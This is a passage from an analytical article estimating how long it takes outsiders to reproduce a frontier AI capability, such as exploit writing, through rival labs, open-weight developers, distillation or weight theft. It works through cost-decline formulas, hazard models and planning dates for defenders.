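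Indirect evidence about distillation is mixed. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's weak results on exploits support the allegation that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable. A distilled model might do well on the kinds of task in the outputs it was trained on and badly on others, and those outputs would include few exploits because closed models refuse many requests to write them. K3.1 Pro fits this explanation less well. After roughly three months of further training, it scored about 2.4 times as high as K3 on Moonshot's exploit test, and Moonshot attributes the gain to reinforcement learning. Distillation probably wasn't the main cause of that gain, unless Moonshot had found a way to get many exploits out of closed models.

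DeepSeek-R1 is harder to judge. The agencies date DeepSeek's campaigns to late 2024, just before it released the model, and argue that its $5.6 million training cost leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation. DeepSeek's researchers wrote in 2025 that they hadn't deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, although web pages in their data contained some. The Berkeley experiment shows that the method works on a small scale without o1's answers, but it can't show how much those answers contributed to R1.

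Distillation is less of a threat to a capability that its developer keeps private, because outsiders can't query a model they can't use. The capability is still partly exposed if the developer sells a slightly weaker model to the public. Moonshot and Z.ai couldn't simply have opened accounts with Mythos Preview, but they could have distilled the related models that Anthropic sells. That might have given them much of its hacking skill, if hacking skill follows general coding ability.

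Developers may also get better at blocking distillation. In April, Kratsios argued that the abilities of distilled models might not last as methods of detecting distillation improve, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The three agencies suggested secretly giving suspected distillers slightly altered answers. That could spoil a rival's training data, but honest customers suspected by mistake would also get worse answers.

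### Theft

Outsiders need the least if they steal the model file, because they then need only enough machines to run it, not the method, data or staff to train it. Stealing documents helps less, because the thief still has to do the training. In 2024, the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for taking AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies.

Developers also leak information by accident. Less than two weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, outsiders learned that the model existed because the company had left almost 3,000 files exposed in a misconfigured publishing system, according to SecurityWeek. Nobody reported that the leak had exposed the model's weights.

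A capability that is harder to rebuild is not harder to steal. If a model's skill comes from ten years of laboratory records, or from a training method nobody else has thought of, outsiders may take a long time to reproduce it independently, but a thief could still copy the file that holds its weights.

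## How can the delay be estimated when costs keep falling?

To estimate the delay, one can start with what it would cost to reproduce the capability today, how much an outsider can spend, and how fast the cost is falling. If the cost keeps falling at the rates researchers have recently measured, an outsider with a tenth of the necessary money would wait between about six months and two years. Outsiders have usually taken around six months or less, probably because they can copy part of what the first developer had to pay for.

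### Waiting for the price to fall

Let C be the cost of reproducing the capability today, B the outsider's budget, and h the number of months in which the cost halves. (Here h is a halving time, not a hazard.) After t months the cost is C × 2^(−t/h). The outsider can pay once this has fallen to B, so

delay = h × log₂(C/B)

Suppose C is $1 billion and h is 8 months. An outsider with $100 million needs the price to halve 3.32 times, which takes about 27 months. An outsider with $500 million needs it to halve once, which takes 8 months. The number of halvings depends only on the ratio of cost to budget, so doubling the budget shortens the delay by one halving time.

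For an outsider that already has $1 billion, the formula gives a delay of zero, but the outsider still needs time to do the work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) assumes about three months for a new training run, plus time to find out which methods succeed. A forecaster should add that time to the formula's answer, unless the outsider can improve a model it already has instead of training a new one.

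Budgets also grow. If the outsider's budget doubles every d months, then

delay = log₂(C/B) / (1/h + 1/d)

The outsider with $100 million waits 16 months instead of 27 if its budget doubles every year, and 12 months if the budget grows 3.5-fold a year. Frontier training costs are rising about that fast, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Other estimates are lower. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that the cost of the final training run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts a roughly tenfold rise between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026, which is about a doubling each year.

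Those figures describe the leaders, and outsiders' budgets vary widely. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's computing bill at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. A billion dollars would have covered more than two years of computing at the 2023 rate, but only about nine days at the late 2026 rate. For a rival of that size, the formula will often give a delay of zero. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, so cost is more likely to hold them back, although investors can make up some of the difference.

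Some costs, such as salaries, don't fall as computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI estimated that research staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of the development costs of models such as GPT-4. A follower probably needs fewer researchers, because it doesn't have to explore as much. But suppose $50 million of the $1 billion is a fixed salary bill. The outsider with $100 million then has $50 million left for the remaining costs, which start at $950 million and do fall, and waits 34 months instead of 27. If the fixed part is larger than the budget, the outsider can't afford the project however cheap computing becomes.

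### How fast do costs fall?

The improvement in chips is fairly well measured. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. It barely rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

Estimates of software progress, meaning better algorithms and data, differ far more. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on government control of AI, cites estimates ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year for the fall in compute needed to reach a given ability. A hundredfold fall would take more than four years at the slowest rate and less than 14 months at the fastest.

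Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of ability. They then used families of Meta's LLaMA models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, to see how much ability rises with compute alone. They credited the rest of the improvement at the frontier to software. Their central estimate is that software reduces the compute needed for a given ability 6-fold a year, but it rests on only three families, which gave 4-fold, 5-fold and 20-fold. The full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50.

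MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures something closer to what an outsider experiences. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI.) For each level of ability, the paper fits a line through the models that set successive records for reaching that level with the least compute. On the median line, the compute needed falls 16-fold a year. An average that weights the levels by the author's judgment gives 60-fold. The best-known older study found about 3-fold a year, but it covered only pre-training up to 2023.

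Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews this literature and finds estimates between 1.1-fold and 300-fold a year. The rate is hard to measure because developers seldom publish how much compute they used, benchmarks become too easy to show long trends, and most studies miss much of the progress in post-training. The article gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50, but warns that this guess might change arbitrarily from day to day.

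The table combines these speeds with the trend in chips. The outsider's budget stays fixed.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Wait with half the money | Wait with a tenth of the money |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 7.6 months | 25 months |
| 3-fold | 5.6 months | 18 months |
| 6-fold | 3.8 months | 13 months |
| 10-fold | 3.1 months | 10 months |
| 16-fold | 2.6 months | 9 months |
| 60-fold | 1.9 months | 6 months |

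The wait with half the money is one halving time, so the 8 months in the first example assumed that costs fall more slowly than in any row of the table. Eight months is still a common figure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites three sources that give halving times of 8, 6 and 7.5 months. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the first figure concerns training, the second is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the third, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), concerns the cost of running finished models.

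### The leader moves too

An outsider that catches up with today's capability hasn't necessarily caught up with the leader. Pilz and colleagues, adapting a 2020 paper on data by Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, argue that cheaper training both widens access and keeps the leader ahead. In their model, the biggest spenders reach a new capability first, companies with moderate budgets reach it later, and individuals may eventually follow. The lead grows if the leader's spending rises faster than everyone else's, as they say it historically has.

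The figures from Ho and colleagues can turn this into a lag in months, although they don't do so themselves. On their scale, ability rises by 0.168 times the natural logarithm of compute, so a tenfold advantage in compute is worth

0.168 × ln 10 ≈ 0.39 units

whatever the state of the algorithms. The frontier has been rising by about 0.55 units a year. A follower with equally good methods and a tenth of the compute is then

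0.39 / 0.55 ≈ 0.70 years

behind, or 8.4 months. Using the lowest and highest values from the three LLaMA families gives 6 to 10 months.

If the frontier moved twice as fast, the same follower would be only 4.2 months behind, but the difference in ability would be just as large. A lag can therefore shrink because the whole field has sped up, even if the follower is no closer in ability.

### Against the record

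A tenfold spending gap is roughly right for comparing Chinese and American developers. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. The predicted 8.4 months fits the lag of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks, but it is about twice the four-month average on Epoch AI's index. For hacking, Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 matched the scores the best closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. The prediction is about right or somewhat too long, depending on the test.

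Individual models allow a stricter test of the cost formula. Epoch AI has published training compute and overall scores for several closed models and for open-weight models that later scored about the same. The table shows the delay predicted for each pair from the difference in compute, assuming that software improvements reduce the compute required 10-fold a year.

| Closed model | Open-weight model | Ratio of compute | Predicted delay | Actual delay |
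|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 8 | 11 months | 3.1 months |
| GPT-5 | Kimi K2.5 | 11 | 13 months | 5.7 months |
| Grok 4 | Kimi K2.5 | 86 | 23 months | 6.6 months |

The formula overestimates the delay by a factor of two to four in every case. Some of this error comes from the comparison itself. The pairs include only followers that succeeded, Epoch AI labels its compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, and Kimi K2.5 scored slightly below GPT-5. But falling costs alone could explain such short delays only if better software cut the compute requirement at least 170-fold a year, which isn't believable as a general rate.

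The estimate is more likely to be wrong about C, because the first developer's spending is a poor guide to what a follower would have had to pay on the same day. Epoch AI thinks Grok 4, for instance, was probably inefficient for its size. A follower also knows which approach worked, and it may be able to train on the first model's outputs. Epoch AI guesses, on patchy evidence, that this distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold. If it reduces C by a factor of s, the wait falls by h × log₂(s). In the first example, a fourfold reduction would cut the wait from 27 months to 11. The saving from distillation isn't available while the developer withholds the model and sells nothing similar.

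A forecaster is therefore better off starting from the measured lag for a similar capability and using the formula only to adjust it. If outsiders took six months last time, and the most likely follower now has half as much money relative to the cost, the cost must halve once more before the follower can afford it. With a halving time of about three months, the estimate becomes about nine months.

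### Several routes at once

The cost formula follows one outsider on one route. A private capability may be exposed to a rival lab, an open-weight developer, distillation and theft all at once. If each route has its own hazard λ, which can change with time, the chance that the capability is still private after t months is

exp(−∫₀ᵗ [λ₁(s) + λ₂(s) + λ₃(s) + λ₄(s)] ds)

When the hazards change only in steps, the integral is the sum of each hazard multiplied by the number of months it has applied. The values below are invented for illustration.

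| Route | Hazard per month | When it starts |
|---|---|---|
| Rival closed lab | 0.15 | Month 3, when a new training run could finish |
| Open-weight developer | 0.10 | Month 6, when the cost comes within its budget |
| Distillation | 0.05 | Month 6, when the first developer sells a related model |
| Theft | 0.01 | Immediately |

After six months, theft has contributed 0.06 and the rival lab 0.45, for a total of 0.51. The chance that nobody else has the capability is then exp(−0.51), or 60 percent. It is 97 percent at three months, 24 percent at nine and 9 percent at twelve. The median delay is 6.6 months.

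The estimated delay depends on the kind of outsider. If rival labs and thieves keep what they get to themselves while distillers publish their models, the wait until anyone can download the capability depends only on the second and third routes and has a median of 10.6 months. Theft hardly affects the overall median, which would be 6.8 months without it, but it is the only danger for the first three months. A developer that wants a safe head start should therefore put its early effort into guarding the file.

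The sum again assumes that the routes are independent, but a theft, for example, could help a rival lab finish sooner.

This model can include a constant hazard, like the one for exploits, when outsiders lack only an idea they have no reason to look for. If they find the idea at the average rate at which BUSBY's flaws became public, 0.145 a year, and theft adds 0.12 a year, the median wait is 2.6 years. Falling costs don't shorten this wait, because outsiders could already afford to reproduce the capability.

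If outsiders need both the idea and the money, the wait for both is at least as long as the longer of the two waits, so the hazards shouldn't be added. Meanwhile, costs keep falling. If they halve every 8 months, something that costs $1 billion today would cost about $5.5 million after five years. If the idea came out then, many outsiders could afford to use it at once.

### What a budget leaves out

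Export controls can stop an outsider from turning money into compute. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. If smuggling or renting doubles the price an outsider pays, its budget buys half as much compute, which adds one halving time to the delay. That would be 8 months in the first example and about 3 months if costs fall 10-fold a year. If nobody will sell at any price, B has to be measured in chips instead of dollars.

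Chip limits probably do less to stop outsiders from improving their methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 innovations used to train two leading open models. Developers could still have produced half of them with only eight Nvidia H100 chips.

Small developers may benefit less from the innovations, though. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more at larger scale. One was the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In an experiment that Epoch AI describes, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at a tiny compute budget, and 26 times as efficient when the budget was 30 times larger. The researchers had to extrapolate a long way from such small runs to real models. If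 the pattern holds, an outsider with a small budget sees costs fall more slowly than the published rates.

A group that has a model may also lack the compute to run it widely. IAPS argues that a state with plenty of compute could search for flaws in a particular target's software on demand instead of stockpiling them. A group that can run only a few copies of the same model couldn't search on that scale. This limit eases over time too, since *The Price of Progress* estimates that software improvements make models about 3 times more efficient to run each year. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less. Epoch measured general performance, so the wait for a specialized skill such as writing exploits could be longer.

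A change of method can make the estimated delay too short or too long. SemiAnalysis describes a cycle in which one lab finds a new approach and jumps ahead, and the others then work out what it did and catch up. A forecast made just before such a jump will probably be too short for the new capability. Progress may then speed up for everyone, which would make later delays shorter than forecast. Ho and colleagues found that the frontier's yearly gain rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units after about April 2024, so a halving time measured before that date would have been out of date within months.

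The formula also doesn't give a useful estimate of the delay for capabilities that depend on records only one laboratory has, because a larger budget doesn't supply the missing data.

### Which date to plan for

The median delay is useful to a developer that wants to know how long its lead will probably earn money. It is a poor deadline for defenders, because half the time the capability will be reproduced sooner.

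Suppose that each month of being ready too early costs a, and each month of being ready too late costs b. The expected cost is lowest if defenders aim for the date by which

chance that an outsider already has the capability = a / (a + b)

If a month of exposure is as bad as a month of unneeded readiness, the best date to be ready is the median, which is 6.6 months in the example with four routes. If exposure is nine times as bad, the best date is 3.5 months, when the chance that someone has reproduced the capability reaches 10 percent. Nobody knows the ratio exactly, but for hospitals or power grids it is surely well above one.

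Uncertainty about the speed of progress makes the early end even more important. For an outsider with a tenth of the money, the wait is 25 months at the low end of the software range (2-fold) and 6 months at the high end (50-fold). A defender who plans for a wait in the middle will be unprepared if progress is fast.

Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) recalls that in May 2026, Amodei said China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Kimi K3 rivaled the leading American models on key benchmarks, although it did much worse at writing exploits. GLM-5.3 followed in August, with a measured lag in hacking of 6 to 7 months. That lag fell within Amodei's range, but a defender who had prepared for the midpoint of nine months would have been two or three months late.
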